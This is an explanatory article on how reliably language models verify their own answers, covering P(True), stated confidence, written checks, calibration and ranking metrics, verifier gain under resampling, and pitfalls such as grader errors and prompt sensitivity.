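# How reliably language models verify their own outputs

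## What it means for a model to check its own answer

In self-verification, a language model judges whether its own answer is correct. The model first answers a question, and a second request then gives it the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), set the pattern for much of the later research. The researchers had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer questions and then asked the same models whether the answers were true.

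When a model is asked to check its answer, it generates its reply the same way it generated the answer.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Its units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. The model computes a score $z_i$ for each token, and a formula named the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

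$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) applies the formula to the words "The dog chased" with a toy vocabulary of three tokens. At a temperature of $\tau = 1$, scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car" become probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The software then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. Whoever runs the model can choose the temperature. Lowering it to 0.5 raises the probability of "cat" to about 0.86, while raising it to 2 reduces that probability to about 0.50, so less likely words turn up more often. Because tokens are drawn at random, the same model can answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly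 on the next.

The scores depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good responses and apply reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more probable when they earn a reward. Human preferences sometimes determine the reward. In mathematics and programming, software can determine it instead, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In a common version, the model writes a batch of attempts at one problem, the software compares each final answer with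 the known solution, and training favours the attempts that matched.

Models often do better when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Reasoning models are those that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A reasoning system tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean. A system without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube", then gave what looks like a check, a clue-by-clue explanation that matched this wrong answer to every clue. It said, for example, that a sugar cube is white but appears dark once it is in the coffee.

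### One set of weights, two modes

In generating mode, the model receives a question and produces an answer. In judging mode, it receives the question and a proposed answer, and assesses that answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, describe these modes as functions: a solver takes a problem and returns a solution, while a verifier takes a problem and a solution and returns 1 or 0. In self-verification, the same model, with the same weights, acts as both solver and verifier.

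A model may check its "own" answer without being able to tell that it wrote it. Kadavath and colleagues note in a footnote that a language model usually has no explicit way to tell whether it wrote a given token or a third party supplied it. If an experimenter pastes the model's answer into a fresh prompt, the prompt need not mention who wrote it.

Experiments also differ in how much of its own work the model sees when it judges its answer. Kadavath and colleagues show it the sampled answer in a new prompt. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) feeds back the model's full response, including any working, rather than the short answer extracted from it. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) have the model write its reasoning, answer and confidence figure in one continuous output, so the figure comes after the whole chain of thought. All of these count as self-verification,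 but a judgement made with the working in view rests on different evidence from a judgement of a bare name or number, so comparing their results requires care.

Judging mode differs from the probability that a model gives its answer while generating it. That probability, the answer likelihood, is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so it depends on wording as well as truth. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" express the same fact, and the model has to divide its probability among these and all the other phrasings, so a correct answer in an unusual form can have a tiny likelihood. Judging mode holds the wording fixed and asks the model about the claim. This does not prove that the second request is worth the extra computation. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) uses the likelihood, which requires no second request, as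 the baseline for self-checks, and finds that whether a self-check beats it depends on the task and the model.

### Three ways of asking

Kadavath and colleagues use the trivia question "Who was the third president of the United States?" as an example. Suppose the model samples the answer "James Monroe". The third president was Thomas Jefferson, and Monroe was the fifth, but a model might well make this mistake because Monroe was a president from the right period.

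One way to get a judgement is to read it from the token probabilities. The prompt repeats the question, gives "James Monroe" as the proposed answer, offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ends where the letter should come. Without sampling, the experimenter looks at the probability the model puts on each option, and the one for "True" is P(True). Some probability usually goes to other tokens, such as a differently capitalised "true". Phalod therefore asks directly for the words, adds up the probabilities of the common variants of each, and divides the total for "True" by the total for both. If the variants of "True" hold 0.24 and those of "False" hold 0.56, P(True) is 0.24/0.80, or 0.30.

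The model can also state a confidence in words. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* uses a typical prompt, which shows the question and the proposed answer and requests a number from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). If the model writes "30" for James Monroe, that differs from a P(True) of 0.30, because P(True) is a quantity inside the model's computation and the "30" is text, generated like any other. The model has a distribution over all the numbers it could write, so at a temperature above zero another run might produce "85". A user can get a stated confidence through a chat window, but P(True) requires access to the probabilities themselves, which the model's provider may not expose.

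The third way is a written check. Lu and colleagues give the model the problem and the answer, have it reason in writing, and require it to finish with a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". For the trivia question, the check might list Washington, Adams and Jefferson, observe that Monroe came later, and end in "incorrect". The model can base its verdict on information that was in neither the question nor the answer, because it wrote that information down while reasoning. The reasoning can also go wrong, as with the sugar cube. A written check takes more computation than P(True), which needs a single pass through the model, while Lu and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tokens for each check. It also gives only a yes or a no, not a degree of confidence. One way to get a finer scale is to run the check several times and count the "correct" verdicts.

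### Predicting, correcting, and judging someone else

Three other abilities resemble self-verification closely enough that discussions often run them together with it.

A model can predict whether it will get a question right before it answers, or judge an answer it has already given. Kadavath and colleagues call the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know", and see the two tasks as different in kind. Judging whether James Monroe was the third president is a question about the world, even if the model proposed Monroe, while predicting whether the model can name the third president is a question about the model. In Finlay and colleagues' notation, where $x$ is the question, $z$ is the reasoning, $\hat{y}$ is the answer and $c = 1$ means "correct", the prediction estimates $P(c=1 \mid x)$ and the judgement estimates $P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$. If a model gets a question right in seven runs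 out of ten, the ideal prediction is 70% each time, while the ideal judgement is 100% for the seven correct answers and 0% for the other three.

A model can accurately predict how likely it is to answer a question correctly without being able to judge whether a particular answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". About three quarters of the whole numbers in that range are composite, so a model that picked at random would be right to predict about a 75% chance of success, even if it didn't know what a composite number is. To judge one particular number, it would have to find out whether that number has factors other than 1 and itself.

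In experiments, the two requests can be worded almost identically. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) first shows a model only the problem, tells it not to solve it, and asks for its chance of success as a percentage. It then shows the model the problem with its answer and asks for the chance that the answer is right. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares confidence stated before and after the answer on 1,800 samples per domain. In nearly all settings, confidence stated afterwards matches the real success rate more closely and better distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The improvements are mostly modest and are largest in mathematics, presumably because working through a problem reveals difficulties that the question alone does not show.

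In self-correction, a model revises its answer as well as judging it. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had models answer, write a critique and then answer again, with no outside help. For Claude Haiku 4.5, on the multiple-choice part of a benchmark of hard reasoning tasks, revision changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. This change doesn't measure how well the model judges its answers, because final accuracy counts it as a failure when the model correctly rejects its first answer but replaces it with another wrong one. That may have happened with some of the answers that were wrong both before and after revision, which were more than half of the total.

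The fourth case is cross-model verification, where one model judges an answer that a different model produced. Lu and colleagues divide it further by whether the two models belong to the same family (different sizes of Meta's Llama 3, for instance). The prompt can be identical to the one used in self-verification, but a model that judges its own answer has the same gaps in knowledge that may have caused the mistake, while a different model may have different gaps. A good record at grading other models' work is therefore weak evidence that a model can grade its own.

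### Why anyone relies on self-checks

If an outside check exists, it is usually the better choice. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives two examples of what a dependable check makes possible. The rules of Go determine who has won, which allowed the program AlphaGo Zero to reach superhuman strength purely by playing against itself. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically, helped Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reach the silver-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most questions have no such check. No program can verify a legal argument or a diagnosis, and comparing answers with a key, as in the reinforcement learning described above, requires somebody to already have the key.

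People can check a model's answers up to a point. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, note that expert labels are expensive and hard to scale, and that human feedback may stop being informative once a model approaches human ability in a field. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* goes further, arguing that in science, strategy, law and medicine people can no longer reliably grade work that exceeds their own. Even if only the milder view is right, we need checks that don't require a human expert each time, and the cheapest candidate for the job is the model that wrote the answer.

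The simplest use of self-checking is abstention, in which a system ranks its answers by the model's confidence in them and withholds the lowest-ranked ones or passes them to a person. Another use is choosing among several answers. Lu and colleagues test a simple version, in which the model keeps producing solutions until the verifier accepts one, for up to ten attempts. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a far more compute-intensive version from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One model writes 64 proofs of a theorem and 64 separate analyses of each, then rewrites the best proofs to address the faults it found. It repeats this until a proof passes all 64 analyses or it has completed 16 rounds.

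Self-checks can also produce training data. DeepSeek had a trained verifier grade new proofs, with further passes to confirm that the faults it reported were real. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic grades replaced human ones entirely. The proof writer and the verifier each started from a version of the other, so this falls between self-verification and cross-model verification. Errors matter more in this use than in the others, because a false "correct" in training data teaches the model to repeat the mistake, while one in a question-answering system lets through a single bad answer.

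A model checks its answer with the same weights that produced it, which raises the question of where any new information could come from. The usual reply is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Stav and colleagues include the satisfiability problem, in which the task is to set variables to true or false so that a logical formula comes out true. Finding a setting that works can be very hard, but testing a proposed one is routine. On these problems, the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% after revision, and the model changed no correct answers to wrong ones. With a question such as who the third president was, the model can test "James Monroe" only by using the same knowledge it needed to answer, though recognising a wrong name may be easier than recalling the right one. Whether models judge better than they generate therefore probably depends on the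 kind of question.

A good ranking of answers is also not enough for every purpose. A user who sees "70%" will want about seven in ten such answers to be right, a property called calibration. A model could rank its good answers above its bad ones and still state figures that are all too high. A model's check can also miss errors. Before Shao and colleagues trained their proof generator to assess its own proofs, they prompted it to write and assess a proof in the same response. It tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found the flaws. The same generator could improve a proof when given outside criticism.

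## How self-verification is measured

To measure self-verification, a researcher needs a set of the model's answers, a grade for each answer and the model's own judgement of each. The grade $y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model's judgement is a score $p_i$, which might be P(True), a stated confidence or a yes or no. Researchers summarise these numbers in different ways because the scores have different uses, and a score that works very well for one use can be useless for another. Scores can be used to tell a user how likely an answer is to be right, to withhold doubtful answers, or to choose among several answers to one question.

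### Reporting a probability

If users are going to read the score as a probability, it has to be calibrated. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and compares the average score in each bin, $\bar p_b$, with the share of correct answers there, $\bar y_b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\left|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\right|$$

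Here $|B_b|$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to each of 100 answers, of which 50 are correct, and 90% confidence to each of another 100, of which 90 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 points and zero, so the ECE is 0.10. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Phalod uses 10, while *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses 15.

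A model can get a perfect ECE without knowing anything about its individual answers. If it is right 80% of the time and gives every answer 80%, its ECE is zero. The Brier score catches this, because it compares each score with the outcome for that particular answer:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A model that rates every answer 0.8 and is right 80% of the time gets 0.16, while one that rates every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0 gets 0. The expected Brier score is lowest when the rating matches the actual chance that the answer is right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, a rating of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a rating of 1. Because the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number, a poor result could come from either.

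Both measures assume that the score is meant as a probability, so *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) instead uses AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. The paper studies stated confidence, which is often on the wrong scale, and agreement between repeated answers, which can take only a few values when there are few samples.

### Deciding when to abstain

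A system that withholds its most doubtful answers needs scores in the right order, whatever their scale. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with half credit for a tie. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) writes it as

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C^+ = C^-)$$

where $C^+$ and $C^-$ are the scores of the correct and the wrong answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC can go with poor calibration. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which tests models on medical questions, Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331, because it was badly overconfident.

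To draw the ROC curve, a researcher picks a threshold and accepts every answer that scores at or above it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers accepted, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers accepted. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduces one, and plotting TPR against FPR at every threshold traces the curve. A model that replies only "correct" or "incorrect" gives a single point.

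AUROC still leaves out what the operator of such a system most wants to know, which is how many questions it will answer and how many of those answers will be wrong. The risk–coverage curve shows this directly. Sort the answers from most to least confident and keep the top fraction $c$, which is the coverage. The risk is the error rate among the answers kept:

$$\mathrm{risk}(c) = 1 - \frac{1}{cN}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top } cN} y_i$$

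Phalod reports how the error rate of the open model Qwen-7B changes with the share of questions it answers on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The model gets 39.8% wrong if it answers everything. Keeping only the half of its answers with the highest P(True) cuts that to 12.1%. If at most 10% of the answers given may be wrong, the system can answer 46.3% of the questions when it selects them by P(True), but 0.9% when it selects them by length-corrected answer likelihood.

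The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. It depends on both how accurate the answers are and how well the scores rank them. If the ranking is random, the risk stays near the overall error rate at every coverage, so the AURC is about equal to the error rate. In Phalod's tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B answered 27.8% of ARC-Challenge correctly and had an AURC of 0.722 when its answers were ranked by length-corrected likelihood, which matches its error rate to three decimals. A weak model can therefore have a worse AURC than a strong one even if it ranks its answers better. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) includes a measure that accounts for this by placing the curve on a scale from random rejection to an ideal ranking that rejects every wrong answer first.

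### Why the more accurate verifier can be less useful

When the model gives verdicts instead of scores, the share of verdicts that are right is an obvious but potentially quite misleading measure. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct. Verifier A accepts all 80 correct answers and 18 of the 20 wrong ones, so 82% of its verdicts are right. Verifier B accepts 60 of the correct answers and 2 of the wrong ones, so 78% of its verdicts are right, even though it rejects 18 of the wrong answers and A rejects only 2.

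| | Accept everything | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 80% | 82% | 78% |
| Precision | 80% | 81.6% | 96.8% |
| Verifier gain | 0 points | 1.6 points | 16.8 points |

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which is 80 out of 98 for A and 60 out of 62 for B. Lu and colleagues subtract the accuracy of all the answers from it to get the verifier gain:

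$$\text{Gain} = \text{Precision} - \text{Accuracy of the answers}$$

B is less accurate than a rule that accepts every answer, even though almost all the answers it accepts are right. The answers A accepts are barely more likely to be right than unchecked ones, yet A has the higher F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate (0.90, against 0.85 for B). The false positive rate is also easy to misread. A accepts 90% of the wrong answers, but only 18.4% of the answers it accepts are wrong, because there were few wrong answers to begin with.

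B's strictness makes it reject 20 correct answers. If the system abstains whenever the verifier rejects an answer, which verifier is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, award one point for each correct answer accepted and subtract a penalty for each wrong one, trying penalties from 0 to 8. With a penalty of 1, A scores 62 and B scores 58, but with a penalty of 2, A scores 44 and B scores 56. If the system tries again after each rejection, rejecting a correct answer mainly wastes computation, and precision matters much more.

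### Comparing questions and comparing answers

The measures described so far pool the answers to all questions. They can completely fail to capture how well a model chooses among several answers to the same question.

A model's scores for its own answers can be perfectly calibrated and have a high AUROC, yet be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. For example, a model might answer half of its questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If it scores every answer to an easy question 0.9 and every answer to a hard one 0.1, two answers to the same question always get the same score. Calibration is perfect, because 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are right and 10% of those scored 0.1 are. The AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. Nine in ten correct answers come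 from easy questions and nine in ten wrong answers come from hard ones, so the correct answer scores higher with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The two tie with probability 0.18, so the AUROC is $0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90$.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, use a nearly identical example and measure the two abilities separately. They measure discrimination within questions by computing the AUROC for each question and averaging it over the questions that have both right and wrong answers. They measure discrimination across questions by taking the mean score for each question and computing how often the question with the higher success rate in a pair also has the higher mean. The score in the example would get 0.5 within questions and 1 across them. They tested five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, using four measures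 of how concentrated the token probabilities were while the model wrote. For every model, all four measures discriminated better across questions than within them, and GPT-OSS-20B was near chance within questions. These scores come from generating mode, so the result may not apply to judging mode.

In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) tested how well nine open models from 2024 judge their own responses. They sampled 30 responses to each question, had the model score each one, and used the scores as weights in a majority vote. After rescaling, scores of 0 or 1 written by the model had the best calibration, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.005, but they picked out the correct response in only 52.2% of right–wrong pairs from the same question. P(True) had an ECE of 0.030 but picked out the correct response in 62.3% of pairs.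 P(True) also worked better as a weight. With ten responses per question, voting weighted by P(True) needed 46% fewer responses than a plain vote to reach the same accuracy, compared with 10% fewer for the 0-or-1 scores.

Within-question figures from different studies are not always comparable, because the studies may weight questions differently. Taubenfeld and colleagues pool the pairs of right and wrong responses from all questions, so a question with 15 right and 15 wrong responses contributes 225 pairs, while a question with 29 right and 1 wrong contributes 29. Zhou and colleagues give each question equal weight.

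Good ranking within a question doesn't guarantee a good choice either, because the selection rule matters. Zhou and colleagues describe five responses, four with the same wrong answer and one with the right one. If the right response scores 2 and the others score 1 each, the ranking is perfect, but the wrong answer wins a weighted vote by 4 to 2. Taking the top-scoring response would have selected the right answer. However, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that with many candidates, the success of that rule depends on how often the very highest scores go to correct answers. An AUROC averaged over the whole range of scores can hide a problem at the top. Within-question AUROC is the right diagnostic for selection, but researchers should also run the selection rule and count the correct answers it returns.

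### What resampling gains

Lu and colleagues designed verifier gain for resampling until the verifier accepts an answer. They note that, with unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the accepted answer approaches the verifier's precision. For a single question $t$ this is exact. If the model answers it correctly with probability $p_t$, and the verifier has a true positive rate $\tau_t$ and a false positive rate $f_t$ on it, the limit is

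$$\text{Precision}_t = \frac{p_t\,\tau_t}{p_t\,\tau_t + (1-p_t)\,f_t}$$

Stroebl and colleagues describe a limit for any verifier that sometimes passes wrong answers. More attempts raise the chance that the verifier accepts an answer, but they can't raise the accuracy of the answers it accepts.

For a test set of many questions, Lu and colleagues define precision over all problem-solution pairs and compute it from the overall accuracy and the overall true and false positive rates (Appendix A). This pooled precision gives more weight to questions where the verifier accepts more answers, which are mostly easy ones. A resampling system, however, has to return one answer to each question, easy or hard.

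In the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, verifier gain overstates the real gain from resampling by at least 40 points. If the verifier accepts every answer that scores above 0.5, it accepts only answers to easy questions, and 90% of those are correct. Overall accuracy is 50%, so the verifier gain is 40 points. When the system resamples rejected answers, the verifier accepts the first answer to each easy question, which is right 90% of the time, and rejects every answer to the hard ones. If the system then keeps its last attempt, as in Lu and colleagues' tests, that attempt is right 10% of the time, so overall accuracy stays at 50% and the real gain is zero. If a question without an accepted answer counts as a failure, which is Iyengar's convention, accuracy falls to 45%.

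The problem remains when the verifier can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, on easy and hard questions alike. Pooled precision is 72.7%, a gain of 22.7 points, but precision is 96% on the easy questions and 22.9% on the hard ones. These average 59.4%, so resampling would gain only 9.4 points.

In practice, verifier scores partly separate easy tasks from hard ones, as well as correct answers from wrong ones. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, Iyengar finds that the average verifier score for a task correlates with how often the task gets solved. Pooling all tasks inflates the AUROC modestly, from 0.75 within tasks to 0.79. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which covers 15 verifier models in three domains, reports that verifiers accept more of the correct answers on easier problems, but finds no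 consistent trend in how many wrong answers they reject.

Lu and colleagues checked their measure against actual resampling on 144 solver-verifier pairs. Verifier gain correlated with the observed improvement, and the correlation grew stronger as the number of attempts rose from three to ten. This supports using verifier gain to compare pairs. But the correlation doesn't show that a calculated gain of 20 points produces a 20-point improvement in use, and the pooling gives a reason to expect less.

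The generation–verification gap avoids this problem by comparing answers within each question. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, start from the model's distribution over answers, $f(y \mid x)$, and multiply the probability of each answer $y$ to question $x$ by a weight $w$ based on the model's own judgement of it. They rescale the result so that the probabilities for each question again sum to one. If $J$ is the average accuracy over questions, the absolute gap is

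$$\text{gap} = J(f_w) - J(f), \qquad f_w(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w(x,y)$$

The weight can be 1 for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest, which filters the answers, or it can rise smoothly with the score. If all the answers to a question have the same positive weight, the rescaling cancels it out, so a score that only separates easy questions from hard ones produces a gap of zero. For the verifier with rates of 80% and 30%, the gap is the realistic figure of 9.4 points.

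An absolute gap has little room to grow when the model is already good. At 99% accuracy it cannot exceed one point, and the remaining errors are likely to be subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible there:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{J_x(f_w) - J_x(f)}{1 - J_x(f)}\right]$$

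where $J_x$ is the accuracy on question $x$. Going from 90% to 95% on a question removes half of the errors and counts as 0.5, while going from 10% to 15% counts as about 0.06. The relative gap can also swing violently in the other direction, since a fall from 90% to 80% counts as −1.

### Where measurements go wrong

Even when calculated correctly, the gain from verification depends on how many of the answers were correct to begin with. Verifier B had a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 10%, which gave a gain of 16.8 points on answers that were 80% correct. With the same two rates, it would gain 45.2 points if the answers were 20% correct and 4.3 points if they were 95% correct. A stronger model may therefore gain less from checking itself because it has fewer errors to remove, even if it judges answers just as well. Reporting the two rates and the accuracy alongside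 the gain lets a reader tell whether a smaller gain reflects worse judgment or fewer errors.

As models improve, they also make fewer errors on older benchmarks, which makes those benchmarks poorly suited to studying whether models recognise their mistakes. The rheumatology study computes an AUROC only for models with at least five correct and five wrong answers, and on one set of exam questions GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made too few mistakes to qualify. Luna made four errors in each of two languages. A rule that withheld answers scored below 0.90 held back 37 answers in Spanish to catch three errors and 45 in English to catch four.

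Changing the prompt's wording can affect the result as much as changing the model. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) tested three prompts for having QwQ-32B check solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The model's F1 score was 40.1 when prompted for a decision on each step, 50.6 when prompted for a single yes or no, and 65.4 when prompted for the number of the faulty step. The highest-scoring prompt also produced the most unusable replies, at 18.3%, so the result also depends on how those replies are counted. R1-Qwen-14B, the other model compared, varied by only about five points.

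The choice of confidence score also affects the result. *Not One Belief* (2026) compares several scores on the same conversations. At the first turn, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.564, while P(True) and answer likelihood were both near 0.85. After the user had tried to persuade the model, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.729 and that of answer likelihood fell to 0.630. A claim that a model "knows when it is wrong" therefore means little unless it specifies the score and the prompt used.

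Then there is the grader. Benchmarks contain wrong reference answers, and for free-text answers researchers often rely on word overlap with a reference or on another language model. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show how random grading errors pull AUROC towards 0.5. If the grader flips each grade with probability $\varepsilon$,

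$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \mathrm{AUROC}\,(1 - 2\varepsilon) + \varepsilon$$

so a true 0.90 becomes 0.82 with 10% errors. That formula fits a test with as many wrong answers as right ones, and when wrong answers are rare the damage is greater. Take 1,000 answers of which 950 are correct, and a grader that errs 5% of the time. It marks about 48 correct answers as wrong, which is as many as the truly wrong answers it catches. Half of the recorded errors are then not errors at all, and a true AUROC of 0.90 comes out near 0.70, where the formula gives 0.86.

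Given enough data, random grading errors leave the ranking of competing methods unchanged, but systematic errors can change it. When Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the grader most favourable to each method, the share of cases in which perplexity (a score based on answer likelihood) ranked in the top three rose from 12.5% to 44%, and the share for P(True) rose from 25% to 37.5%. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), poor automatic graders moved the worst of seven methods up to between second and fourth place. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging results over several model graders, or using tasks such as programming and mathematics where software can check the answer exactly.

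Even software tests can accept incorrect programs. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as the grader. If they had used the original tests for both, every incorrect program that passed the verifier would have counted as correct. Self-verification has the same risk if the grader is the model under test or a closely related model, because the grader may accept the same false answers as the verifier.

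Finally, testing a model on answers that other models wrote can give a misleading measure of self-verification. These answers are convenient because many datasets include them already graded, but a verifier's true and false positive rates also depend on which model wrote the answers. On three programming benchmarks, Iyengar finds that wrong programs from more capable generators are more likely to pass the verifier. For verifiers that give a score, he traces this to the acceptance threshold, which would have to change with the generator. A strong model tested on a weak model's mistakes may therefore look like a better judge of its own work than it is. Lu and colleagues report results for a model's own answers separately for this reason, though their prompt tells the verifier that it is a teacher marking a student's answer, even when the verifier wrote the answer itself.

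## Reading a judgement from token probabilities

Software can compute P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being true, before the model writes its verdict. This takes no training and only one extra pass through the model.

### From two logits to a probability

Once the model has answered, the software puts the question and the answer into a True/False prompt and runs the model once. It then reads the logits of the two options, which are the raw scores that go into the softmax. If these are $z_T$ and $z_F$,

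$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{z_T}}{e^{z_T}+e^{z_F}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_T-z_F)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two logits. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 5 gives 0.993.

The formula ignores the rest of the vocabulary. *Inside-Out* (2025), for example, applies the softmax to the letters "A" and "B" alone. This always produces a number between 0 and 1, even if the model was about to write something else. If a model puts 1% on "True", 1% on "False" and 98% on "The", P(True) is 0.5, the same as for a model that splits all its probability evenly between the two verdicts. The combined probability of the two options is therefore worth checking before relying on P(True).

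The spelling variants that Phalod pools include tokens with a space in front of the word. In terms of logits, pooling means adding up exponentials:

$$z_T = \log \sum_{v \in \mathcal{T}} e^{z_v}$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tokens that spell "True". The same sum over the variants of "False" gives $z_F$. Suppose the logits are 1 for "True" and 2 for "False" without the space, and 3 and 1 with it. Reading only the tokens without the space gives a P(True) of 0.27, while pooling gives 0.69.

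*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) says the drawbacks of such measures include needing internal probabilities and a restricted output format. Its method for commercial models samples several answers, groups them by meaning and uses each group's share of the answers as the confidence.

### Why the likelihood of an answer is not enough

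Answer likelihood requires no extra computation, so P(True) would be unnecessary if likelihood measured correctness. One obstacle is that the model splits a correct answer's probability among all its phrasings.

An answer's likelihood also falls with its length. An answer of 5 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a likelihood of 0.59, while an answer of 50 such tokens has a likelihood of 0.005. Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens removes this effect, since both answers then score 0.9 per token. But the average can hide a guess. Suppose a sentence of 20 tokens makes only one factual claim, a year, and the model gives the year a probability of 0.1 and every other token 0.98. The sentence scores 0.87 per token, so it looks fairly reliable even though the year is a guess.

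P(True) takes the answer as fixed text and measures the model's confidence that its claim is true. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, give an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was asked which US state produces the most peaches. Three differently worded answers naming California, which is correct, scored 0.98 or 0.99, while an answer naming Georgia, a common misconception, scored 0.42.

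The wording problem also affected a method tested by Kadavath and colleagues. They sampled 200 answers to each question and measured how widely the model spread its probability over them, expecting it to repeat the same answer when it could answer correctly. The method worked to some extent for trivia. On HumanEval's programming tasks, it worked less well as the models grew, because larger models often wrote different correct programs for the same task.

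### The original experiments

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The tasks were trivia questions (TriviaQA), filling in a missing word in a passage (LAMBADA), arithmetic, school mathematics problems (GSM8k) and programming problems (HumanEval). The largest model did well at judging answers it had not written. When it judged the right answer and a random wrong one from existing multiple-choice questions, it was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

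Judging its own samples was harder for the model. Without examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. The paper calls this condition "zero-shot", although the prompt contained six worked examples resembling arithmetic, trivia and fill-in-the-blank questions. P(True) was still noticeably higher for the 52B model's correct samples than for its incorrect ones, so it helped distinguish them despite its poor calibration.

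Putting 20 examples from the task into the prompt improved calibration more than AUROC. A plausible reason is that the examples show how often answers to this kind of question are right, which shifts all the scores up or down but reveals little about any one answer.

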